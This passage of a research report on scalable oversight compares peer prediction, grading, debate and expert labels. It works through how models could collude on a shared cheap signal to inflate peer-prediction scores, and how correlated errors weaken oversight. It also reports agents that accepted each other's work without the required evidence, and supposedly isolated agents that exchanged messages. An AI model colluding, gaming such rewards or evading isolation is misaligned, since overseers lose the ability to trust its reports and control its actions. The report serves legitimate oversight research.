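Other researchers have found similar strengths in methods that score shared information. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) replaced the predictor's probabilities with a model called the critic, which judges whether two responses come from the same task. The score, called TVD-MI, is the share of same-task pairs that the critic recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus one. A critic that gets 90% of the same-task pairs and 80% of the mismatched pairs right gives a score of 0.7, and one that guesses at random gives zero on average.

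The researchers tested this on ten datasets of translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o mini wrote about 30 versions of each text. Some were faithful or changed only the style, while others distorted the content or were low-effort. The same model also acted as critic and grader, so the comparison depended on what the researchers asked it rather than on its ability.

TVD-MI clearly separated good versions from bad ones on all ten datasets. The grader did so on nine when it had the source text and on four when it didn't. Without the source, it rated the bad versions higher on three datasets. On news articles, it gave summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory a score of 0.78 and summaries written by people 0.12, based on the comparisons each won.

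Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts without changing their content. The table shows how often a pair of faithful summaries scored higher than a pair containing a bad one; guessing would give 0.5. The grader's figures are based on each summary's average result against the others.

| Alteration | TVD-MI | Log-probability score | Grader with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
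| Changing the case of letters | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Adding format tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Padding with extra characters | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Inserting a repeated pattern | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Of these scores, the log-probability score is the most similar to the one Qiu and colleagues use, and it lost more accuracy than TVD-MI under every alteration. If adding tags to every answer can make it less accurate, a model under training might find similar tricks. Robertson and Koyejo did not test deliberate attempts to raise the score, such as packing a summary with details that other summaries are likely to mention.

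Their results also have limits similar to those of the earlier experiments. Most of the versions were written in good faith, so the bad ones never formed a majority. Every method was close to guessing on scientific reviews. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B on two of the datasets, a grader with access to the source beat TVD-MI on both, as the smaller grader had. TVD-MI may therefore be most useful for tasks where the grader has no source to check against.

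*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on seven datasets. Graders agreed best with people's ratings of ordinary text, but they were easier to manipulate than scores based on shared information. The manipulations tested included adding empty sentences and making every claim more extreme. The most robust method was a new version of TVD-MI that splits a reference text into separate claims and checks whether the answer supports each one.

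Xu and colleagues also show how a predictor's errors weaken the theoretical guarantee. If the average score is always within ε of the true mutual information, no manipulation can raise the score by more than 2ε. But this error bound must also hold for manipulated text, where a model is most likely to err, so they conclude that testing is essential.

### Using peers to improve answers

Peer prediction can also raise accuracy without retraining. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one model answer questions while three others, called discriminators, judged whether each answer was correct. All four models had about 7 billion parameters. Each discriminator earned a reward based on how its verdicts related to the others', and an algorithm adjusted its probabilities of saying "correct" over ten rounds.

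The reward is calculated from a two-by-two table of two discriminators' verdicts. If both approve the same two of four answers and reject the other two, the determinant of the table is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. If both approve all four, it is 4 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so they get no reward for agreeing by approving everything. The method multiplies the determinants from two separate batches of questions.

| Test | Best single discriminator beforehand | Best vote by another method | Vote after the game |
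|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over other voting methods reached about 11 points on MMLU. Some of this came from weak discriminators catching up with the strongest, so a fairer comparison is with the best single discriminator, which the final vote beat by 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, even the final vote scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

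Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' verdicts are independent once the truth is known, because each model works separately. This is hard to accept because one of the discriminators was the model that wrote the answers. They tested only factual questions and left adversarial settings to later work, so the experiment provides little evidence about deception.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did train a model, using answers it generated during training. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the habit of adopting a user's opinion. After a user stated a view, SmolLM3-3B answered each true-or-false question 64 times and predicted each time how people would answer. The reward was Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that are more common than predicted.

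Before training, a user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. After training, this fell to 4%, and the model's accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. No one had given the model the correct answers. The test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers ran each version of the training once.

In two other runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. Once all 64 answers match, they all get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from and keeps giving the same answer. This reward, like other forms of peer prediction, can't detect consistently reversed answers, so Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest, as it did here.

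They also compared four forms of peer prediction. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under all four, but only the two that give higher rewards for rarer answers reduced sycophancy. The researchers offer this link only as a conjecture because they tested one dataset. Still, the comparison suggests that a proof of incentive compatibility isn't enough to predict the effects of training.

### The distance to current models

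The models in these experiments are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues used participants with at most 27 billion parameters in their deception tests, and used the 405B Llama model, released in 2024, only to check whether larger models scored higher. By late 2026, OpenAI had a model that could produce the Yang–Mills proof. There appears to be no published test of peer prediction on the answers of a model at that level.

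Results from two small models, one 200 times the size of the other, are weak evidence about how peer prediction would perform on leading models working on open problems. The small participants answered exam questions, and honest ones often agreed because they knew the answer. Two leading models working honestly on an open problem might take entirely different approaches, and then neither proof would help much in predicting the other.

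Small predictors are also limited by how much text they can hold, because the prompt has to include several full answers. SmolLM could hold so little that Qiu and colleagues had to cut its marked examples from six to three when they used it as a grader. It could not read even one long proof, so it could not compare two.

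## Shared errors and collusion between models

Peer prediction treats agreement between two participants as a sign of knowledge if the predictor did not expect it, but they may agree because they make the same mistake or coordinate their answers. Grading and debate also need models that are independent of each other. A grader is unlikely to catch an error it would make itself. A debater exposes an opponent's false claim only if it recognises the claim as false and has a reason to attack it.

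Models trained on much the same text, or on one another's answers, can learn the same error without coordinating. Their answers may then look the same as those of colluding models. A better reward can discourage collusion, but it can't correct an error that the models don't detect.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using published answers from hundreds of models. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

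| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Same wrong option if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even models with nothing in common would pick the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But some of the overlap is hard to explain this way. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they picked the same wrong option 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

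More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

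κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is about a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1). Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. Two models that each get half the questions right would agree on 33% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a κ of 0.85. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

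The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets and within individual subjects. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the overlap in strong models' errors. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are marked as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones.

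The overlap between two models' errors can grow while the number of errors they share falls. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, separates errors that AI models share from errors that only one makes, and considers what happens if progress removes the second kind faster. For example, suppose a model's error rate falls from 30% to 10% while the share of its errors that a second model also makes rises from 40% to 70%. Shared errors then fall from 12% of questions to 7%. But the share of the first model's errors that the second could catch also falls, from 60% to 30%.

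Models from different companies still appear to make overlapping errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models' reasoning is, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

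Both 2025 studies found that overlap grows with capability, but their models are now at least a year old. The forecasting study compared only three models, too few to show whether the trend has continued.

### What shared errors do to the scores

Goel and colleagues also tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

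Every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Part of this is deserved, because accurate models resemble a good grader more closely. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity raises the marks. Proving it would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

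In debate, shared errors can prevent a dispute from starting. Suppose Alice answers 10% of questions wrongly, and Bob, a copy of the same model, would give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases. Even a perfect judge may then hear no objection to Alice's wrong answer on 7% of all questions. If Bob were wrong equally often but independently of Alice, this would happen on at most 1% of questions.

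Peer prediction can rank models wrongly for the same reason. Suppose two related participants are each right 80% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions and agree on 68%, and each would score 0.066 nats from the other. If they are both wrong on 12% instead, they agree on 84% and each scores 0.253 nats. An unrelated participant that is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them on 74% of questions, which gives 0.120 nats per pairing. The related participants therefore average 0.187 nats each, while the most accurate participant averages 0.120 and comes last, even though the predictor's probabilities are exact.

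### Agreeing on something easy

Participants can also agree without trying to answer the question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade one another's essays. A student has to read an essay carefully to learn something about its quality, but can see its length, formatting and rough number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. If every student bases the grade on length, the grades will agree closely but may have little to do with quality. The researchers call information such as length a low-quality signal, and later work calls it a cheap signal.

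They prove that this problem affects every peer prediction method that works for any group of three or more without advance knowledge of how the participants' information is related. For each such method, there is some situation in which everyone does better by reporting the low-effort signal than by reading carefully and being honest. This is because the method uses only the reports, so it can't distinguish between the signals that produced them. If the low-effort signal follows a pattern that earns at least as much reward as the honest one, participants lose no reward by reporting it and save the effort of reading.

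The example with two equally likely answers shows how large the temptation can be. Two honest participants who are right 80% of the time each average 0.066 nats. Suppose that both instead report an arbitrary bit, a 0 or 1 that each can work out from the question but that has nothing to do with the answer. They now agree every time. The predictor can't work out the bit, so it gives each possible report a probability of 50% beforehand. Once it has come to expect agreement, the source's report raises the probability of the target's report to 100%, and the source earns

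ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats.

This is about ten times the honest score. The participants gain even before the predictor has adjusted to the new pattern.

| What participants report | How often the predictor expects agreement | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 68% | 0.066 |
| Shared bit | 68% | 0.307 |
| Shared bit | 95% | 0.642 |
| Shared bit | 100% | 0.693 |

Once everyone reports the bit, a participant who goes back to answering honestly scores poorly, because their answers match the others' only half the time. If the predictor expects agreement 95% of the time, that participant averages −0.83 nats.

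The incentive to collude is strongest on questions participants find hard. If each participant were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, honest reports would score 0.379 nats, and reporting the bit would score less than twice that. If they were always right, both strategies would score the same.

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only honest reports and distortions of each participant's own private answer. Both participants also have the shared bit, and the theorem doesn't limit how closely their reports of it can agree. If participants can observe such a bit, the theorem's premise is false and its guarantee doesn't apply.

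A capability gap should make such signals easier to find, because participants further ahead of the predictor can recognise more features of a question that it can't. The source is rewarded for the bit only if the participants can work it out and the predictor can't. If the predictor could work it out too, it would already be certain of the target's report, and the source would score zero. If it could guess the bit with 90% accuracy, the source would score 0.325 nats. This is an inference from the scoring rule, not an experimental result.

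If the inference is right, it weakens the case for small predictors. The experiments in which small predictors did well don't rule this out, because the liars in them had not coordinated, even when they were the majority.

### Approving work without checking it

Coordination may also develop between models that check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents over ten rounds. In each round, both agents completed a task and then reviewed each other's work. The instructions allowed an agent to accept work only after seeing the full record of how the other agent had done it. In the main test, the record was too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything.

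The feedback worked against the rule by showing agents after each round whether their verdicts had matched the truth. The work was correct about 87% of the time and a correct verdict earned 10 points, so accepting without evidence earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Two copies of Qwen3.6-27B both accepted unseen work in 65% of rounds. Among ten models that other researchers had tested in the same setting, the rate ranged from 14% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the tasks, reached 82%.

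Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though it requires no intent to deceive. Each agent learns from accurate feedback that checking doesn't pay, and this lesson gets stronger as the agents get better at their tasks. Suppose a developer gives one point for a correct verdict, takes one away for a wrong one, and adds a fine for accepting bad work. If a share p of the work is correct, rejecting unseen work pays better only when the fine exceeds

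(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

That is about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct and 196 when 99% is.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that deducted a point for accepting work without the record, even if the work was correct. After training, both agents accepted unseen work in only 1% of rounds, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. But the training also used known answers to reward correct verdicts on work whose record had arrived, so it still needs ground truth.

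When nearly all the answers are correct, a grader rewarded only for correct verdicts has an incentive to pass everything, since almost all of its verdicts will be right. Ordinary grading has no check on this leniency, because the graded model has no incentive to dispute high marks.

### Collusion between debaters

Colluding debaters would leave each other's false claims unchallenged, or stage a dispute that leads the judge to an answer both prefer. But if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, any deal that helps one debater hurts the other, who then has a reason to object. In peer prediction, two participants can both gain by coordinating on a shared bit.

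This protection has limits. Debaters that agree to take turns winning average zero, the same as two equally good honest debaters, so the deal doesn't raise or lower their average score. If they care about something else, such as which answer the judge accepts, they may both prefer the deal.

When the same model plays both sides of a debate, its total reward is zero whatever it says, so the payoff works only if training rewards each side's statements according to that side's own result. A side that exposes the other's lie then earns a reward, and training makes such replies more likely, even though the two sides share all their parameters. But training can't reinforce a reply that the model never tries, so two copies could keep leaving a certain kind of falsehood unchallenged.

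In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, described earlier, one model played both sides, and Bob attacked too much rather than too little. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows the payoff can produce real opposition in a model with no known reason to collude. Goel and colleagues leave the effect of similarity between debaters to future work.

### Choosing and separating the models

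The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to use models from different families. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Avoiding both helps, but most of the overlap remains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of companies or families can overstate how independent a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

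A developer could test graders on questions with known answers and choose the one that shares the fewest errors with the model. But models' errors become more similar as their accuracy rises, so the least similar grader may be a weaker one. Combining several graders only partly helps. *Three Ceilings* cites 2026 research in which a panel reduced graders' preference for their own answers but did not eliminate it.

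Isolation is meant to stop models from exchanging messages, but it can be hard to achieve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages. Even perfect isolation doesn't remove shared errors, or a signal that every participant can read from the question with little effort.

Random pairing makes it harder for a small group to benefit from collusion. Suppose two of ten participants report a shared bit, the other eight are honest, and the predictor gives every pair a 68% chance of agreeing. Each colluder scores 0.307 nats when paired with its partner but loses 0.069 on average with anyone else. It averages −0.028 overall and would have done better by being honest. The scheme of Qiu and colleagues already averages over all pairings, which gives the same protection. But if all ten report the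 bit, each scores 0.307 with any partner. The theorems of Gao and colleagues also cover methods that pair participants at random.

A developer can also correct for the low-effort signal directly. Zhang and colleagues did this for workers who copy a language model, by giving credit only for agreement that the model's own answers couldn't explain. But the developer must be able to sample the signal, which is unlikely when only the participants can recognise it.

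### Checking some answers against the truth

Spot checks, in which the developer compares some answers with ground truth, address the problem of low-effort signals more directly, because a signal unrelated to quality won't match the truth. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of handling the unchecked answers, which are to apply peer prediction to them or to pay a fixed amount for them regardless of their content.

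Surprisingly, the fixed payment needs no more checks than peer prediction, and may need fewer. With a fixed payment, a participant's reward doesn't depend on what others do. Honest effort is worthwhile if

probability of a check ≥ cost of effort / extra reward that effort earns when checked.

If participants will make an effort for 1 extra point, and effort raises the reward for a checked answer by 10 points, then checking 10% of answers and giving a fixed payment for the rest is enough to motivate them. Peer prediction needs at least as many checks because they must also outweigh what participants gain by coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove this for methods with an equilibrium in which participants all report some easily observed signal and earn more than they would by being honest, when there are no checks and honest answers take no effort. They report that the methods they knew of meet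 this condition, some of them only with a symmetric scoring rule. Their earlier system for students, which used checks and fixed payments, worked well over three years in a large class.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 nat when the developer checks it, and an incorrect one earns nothing. An honest participant is right 80% of the time, while the shared bit matches the truth 50% of the time. If peer prediction sets the reward for unchecked answers, the developer must check about 68% of answers before a group earns more by being honest than by sharing the bit. Raising the reward for a correct checked answer to 10 nats lowers this to about 17%. If unchecked answers earn a fixed reward instead, the group earns more by being honest whenever there is any chance of a check, provided that honest answers take no extra effort.

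A fixed payment can keep models honest, but it can't rank them because it gives the developer no information about the unchecked answers. The developer could instead estimate each model's accuracy from the checked answers alone, if there are enough of them. Peer prediction scores might also help to rank the models, but the developer would have to use the checked answers to confirm that more accurate models score higher.

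Spot checks also depend on which questions the developer can check. Gao and colleagues assume that trusted evaluators can assess any item and that participants use the same strategy on all of them. If a model can tell which questions the developer can check, it could answer those honestly and report a shared signal on the rest.

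## Which assumptions weaken first as models pass their overseers

On the hardest questions, nobody can establish the right answer, so developers can't spot-check and have to rely on whichever trust assumptions still hold. Which assumption fails fastest as the capability gap grows depends on what is being compared.

The assumptions could be compared by how large the capability gap between model and overseer must be before each one fails. They could also be compared by how suddenly they fail. If an overseer's accuracy falls by a point or two with each new model, the developer has time to respond, but not if it collapses between one model and the next. A third comparison could be whether the developer can notice the failure without ground truth, since an early but obvious failure may do less harm than a later one that nobody notices.

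Disagreement between overseers is a common warning sign, but it can become rarer even when they make just as many errors. Suppose two graders mark answers right or wrong, and each is mistaken on 10% of them. If each grader shares 40% of its errors with the other, they disagree on 12% of answers. If each shares 80%, they disagree on only 4%. A developer might conclude that the graders had improved, although each is still wrong 10% of the time.

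### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. For each game, they recorded how often every overseer beat every opponent and calculated the Elo ratings that best reproduced those results. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

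They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, g, as measured by Chatbot Arena. They assumed that skill at a game, E, follows a line with up to three parts:

- E = E₁ when g is at most g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ when g is at least g₂, because more ability no longer helps.

Here α is the number of points of game skill gained for each point of general ability. The models in a given game may not cover all three parts of the line, so the researchers also tried a straight line and lines with only one flat end. They chose the version with the lowest value of 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the results under that version. An extra parameter lowers this value only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

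In the debate game, two models argued for assigned, opposing answers over three rounds, and a third model judged the debate as the overseer. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four datasets. Their main results use TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The game measures whether a judge can pick the right side after a short debate, which is much easier than following a dispute through a long proof.

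Judges' ratings rose with their general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because debaters argue against each other. The result was less encouraging in the game where a model hides a flaw in a program, because general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. However, stronger attackers did better because they produced working flaws more often, not because they hid them better.

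The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight succeeds. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. When the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the estimated success rate for the whole chain is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in the hidden-flaws game and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. These rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

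In the figures that Elasky and colleagues cite, debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but most of its lead comes from guessing. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas Engels and colleagues note that random players almost never win the other games. The debate estimate is therefore only 1.7 points above chance, and it falls towards 50% for stronger systems.

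The estimate for a 400-point gap also extends the fitted lines beyond the models tested, whose general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. With 20 questions, the success rate for one pairing has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Testing more pairings on the same questions doesn't show how the results would change with other questions. The experiments date from early 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat with newer models.

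Later papers mostly cite this work as background. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites it on how oversight changes with model performance, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) on how success depends on the gap. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) comes closest to criticizing it, arguing that such measurements lack a theory of how to allocate oversight and proposing one.

### From the grader to the participants

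The assumption behind stronger-model grading, that the grader is more capable than the model, fails first, as soon as the model catches up. It never holds for the strongest model, which has no stronger model to grade it. The grader remains useful for a while, but under the conditions of the theorem by Dorner and colleagues, a grader no more accurate than the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. If the developer can compare the two on questions with known answers, it can easily see that the grader has lost its lead, but the grader's errors on new questions are harder to detect.

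Models overtake people in some fields before others, so the assumption that experts judge accurately doesn't fail everywhere at once. Physicians could no longer improve the average health reply from April 2025 models, while machine-learning researchers could still reject an agent's papers in the summer of 2026. The tests involved different tasks, so they don't show which field models will master first.

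A single expert's accuracy may decline gradually, but the accuracy of a large panel's majority vote can drop sharply as its members' accuracy falls below 50%. If 101 independent experts each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each expert's chance falls to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. The experts would be almost as divided as before, so the developer might not notice that the majority had become worse than guessing.

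Expert honesty depends more on pay and conflicts of interest than on how far the model surpasses the expert. A rater who skips checks to finish sooner will do so whether the model is weak or strong. But a wider gap can make dishonesty more likely, because harder answers take longer to check. If pay per answer stays the same, careful raters earn less per hour, so raters are more tempted to let another model do the work. Honesty could also fail suddenly when a convenient new tool appears.

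A debate judge's reliability on narrow steps may last longer, since a step in a proof need not get harder when the debaters know more mathematics. Elasky and colleagues also show that debate can help despite a wide gap between the number of problems the debater and the judge can each solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solved | Judge solved | Gap | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
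| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 points | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 points | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 points | No |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 points | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 points | Yes |

Debate helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps between critic and judge, and failed in two with much narrower gaps. The wide gaps were all on logic problems and the narrow ones on code, so the task may explain part of the pattern. Debate still requires some gap, because the critic has to know something the judge doesn't.

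Persuasion and obfuscation can make the judge less reliable even on narrow steps. In the detective-story experiment, rhetorical techniques swayed people when the other side didn't respond to them. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. If answers become harder to criticise faster than critics improve, the judge will hear fewer valid objections. Training could make the judge's reliability drop suddenly, because a debater that finds one reliable trick can use it in every debate.

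The predictor's ability to tell honest participants from deceptive ones has not declined so far, even with a participant 200 times its size in tests by Qiu and colleagues. In those tests, though, the scores were a poor guide to whether individual answers were correct. No one knows when this ability would fail, or whether it would decline gradually first.

The developer can detect some of the predictor's errors without ground truth by checking how much probability it gave to the target's actual answer. If a predictor gives each of a thousand answers a 70% chance and only 500 appear, it is overconfident. But a predictor can forecast answers well and still reward false ones, if false answers are easier to forecast.

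Checking the probabilities of rare answers takes far more data. A source can score 10 nats only if the target's answer had a prior probability of at most 1 in 22,000, and confirming such a small probability directly would take tens of thousands of observations. Each extra nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. Robertson and Koyejo point to this kind of exponential barrier in certifying mutual information in the worst case, and their alternative score, TVD-MI, avoids it.

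A good predictor can also become outdated when the participants change. Robertson analyses a scorer fixed in advance on the assumption that answers are honest. This scorer may lower participants' scores when they change how they report, even if their reports lose no information. A scorer that adapts to the new reports avoids that penalty, but it can also learn to reward a shared signal, so a developer has to weigh one problem against the other.

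Independence between participants may weaken as models improve. In separate studies, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. There is less evidence on collusion, and it points slightly the other way. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion between agents, gave some pairs of agents a secret channel but did not instruct them to collude. In those pairs, larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. The paper treats this result as exploratory because it tested too few models and repeated each test too few times.

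Collusion on a shared signal could appear suddenly. In the earlier example, there are ten participants and the predictor expects any pair to agree 68% of the time. A participant still earns more by answering honestly if two of the other nine report a shared bit, but earns more by joining them if three do. The advantage of joining grows with each new recruit, so the whole group could switch soon after the fourth participant does.

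Luo and colleagues found that agents did not start accepting work unseen until late in a run, so a short test might miss the start of such a change. They also note that the penalty needed to deter this changes during training.

The strongest models may also have too few peers. Models from the same developer are more likely to share errors, and a model far ahead of its peers may have information that their answers don't reflect. Rerunning one model, as Robertson proposes, needs no peers but requires the model's behaviour to stay fixed.

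The table compares these assumptions. Its breaking points are in different units, so it can't put every row in a single order.

| Assumption | Breaking point | Manner of failure | Visibility without ground truth | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader is more capable than the model | No gap at all | Lead ends when the model catches up; usefulness declines gradually | Loss of the lead is usually visible; individual errors are not | Strong: follows from the definition, with a theorem on its effects |
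| Expert can spot the model's errors | Varies by field | Gradual for one expert, sudden for a panel near 50% | Partial: disagreement helps, but not when experts err together | Moderate: few fields and few experts |
| Expert reports honestly | No fixed gap | Can be sudden when incentives or tools change | Partial: some copying from models is detectable | Moderate for copying, weak for other dishonesty |
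| Judge is right on narrow steps | Unknown | Gradual, or sudden if training finds a trick | Partial: transcripts may show a judge that has stopped checking | Moderate for short problems, weak for long arguments |
| Predictor's probabilities reward honesty | None found up to 200 times the predictor's size | Unknown | Forecasting errors are partly visible; rewards for false answers are not | Weak beyond small models |
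| Participants are independent | Unknown | Gradual for shared errors, sudden for coordination | Poor: a rise in agreement can look like an improvement | Moderate for shared errors, weak for collusion |

### Does peer prediction last longest?

No published study appears to have run all four schemes on the same tasks. Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with grading and with a method based on the consistency of answers, but did not include debate or labels from human experts. The consistency method's correlations with correctness ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, no better than the other two methods at their best.

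Other comparisons are also incomplete. Engels and colleagues studied four games, but only debate is among the four schemes covered in this report. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that debate experiments don't generalise to other methods. It proposes a common measure, the agent score difference, which shows how much a scheme favours telling the truth over deceiving, but demonstrates it only on debate.

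Without a direct comparison, people can reasonably disagree about which scheme will last longest. The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest that it will be peer prediction, because its resistance to deception grew with the gap while graders fell below chance. They also argue that their theory fits large gaps best, since it treats a gap as private information that one party has and another lacks. Anyone who expects the same result from leading models must make several assumptions:

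- The gap between a leading model and its overseer has the same effects as a difference in size between small models.
- Honest answers to open questions still help to predict one another.
- The participants don't coordinate, and deceptive ones don't share the same false answer.
- A predictor that works on questions with known answers also works on the rest.

The argument about private information is also weaker than it looks, because participants earn nothing for information that doesn't help predict what others will say.

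The opposing view is that peer prediction's weakness is harder to detect than a grader's lack of ability. A developer can see that a grader is less capable than the model and discount its marks. But when participants start to agree more often, the developer can't tell from the scores whether they have all learned the truth or adopted the same convention. If they have adopted a convention, the scheme would appear to be working better even though it had stopped measuring accuracy.

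This view assumes that the participants can find a signal the predictor can't, that something leads enough of them to use it, and that the developer checks too few answers to notice. No published experiment appears to show language models drifting into such a convention to raise their peer prediction scores. The weaknesses of other schemes aren't always visible either. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a judge without a critic, the model's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

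The case for peer prediction is stronger when a developer uses it to compare finished models that have never trained on peer-prediction scores. Nothing has rewarded those models for finding a shared signal, although they may still share errors. Hidden failure is a greater concern in training, because repeated rewards could push several models towards the same convention. The existing training experiment can't show whether this happens, since Qiu and colleagues scored all the answers before training began.

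### Combining the schemes

A combination reduces the trust a developer needs if one part can expose the failure of another. If every part has to work, adding parts makes failure more likely. For example, a system that depends on three independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, has a 73% chance of meeting them all.

When experts can establish the answers, random checks are the clearest way to reduce how much the developer must trust. The developer must still trust the experts on the answers they check, but no longer has to assume that the grader or predictor is right on similar questions.

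Adding a critic can also reduce how much the developer must trust a grader, provided the critic's objections are easy to test. If the critic gives an input on which a program fails, anyone can run the program and confirm the failure, even if the critic is dishonest. But if the critic raises no objection, the developer has to trust that it looked properly and would have reported a flaw. A single critique may be enough, since later exchanges added little in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In the pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

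Formal protocols make this arrangement more precise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that some need only one model instead of two debaters. As in the debate protocols described earlier, people make only a few judgements, so a developer could spend more time on each or ask several experts.

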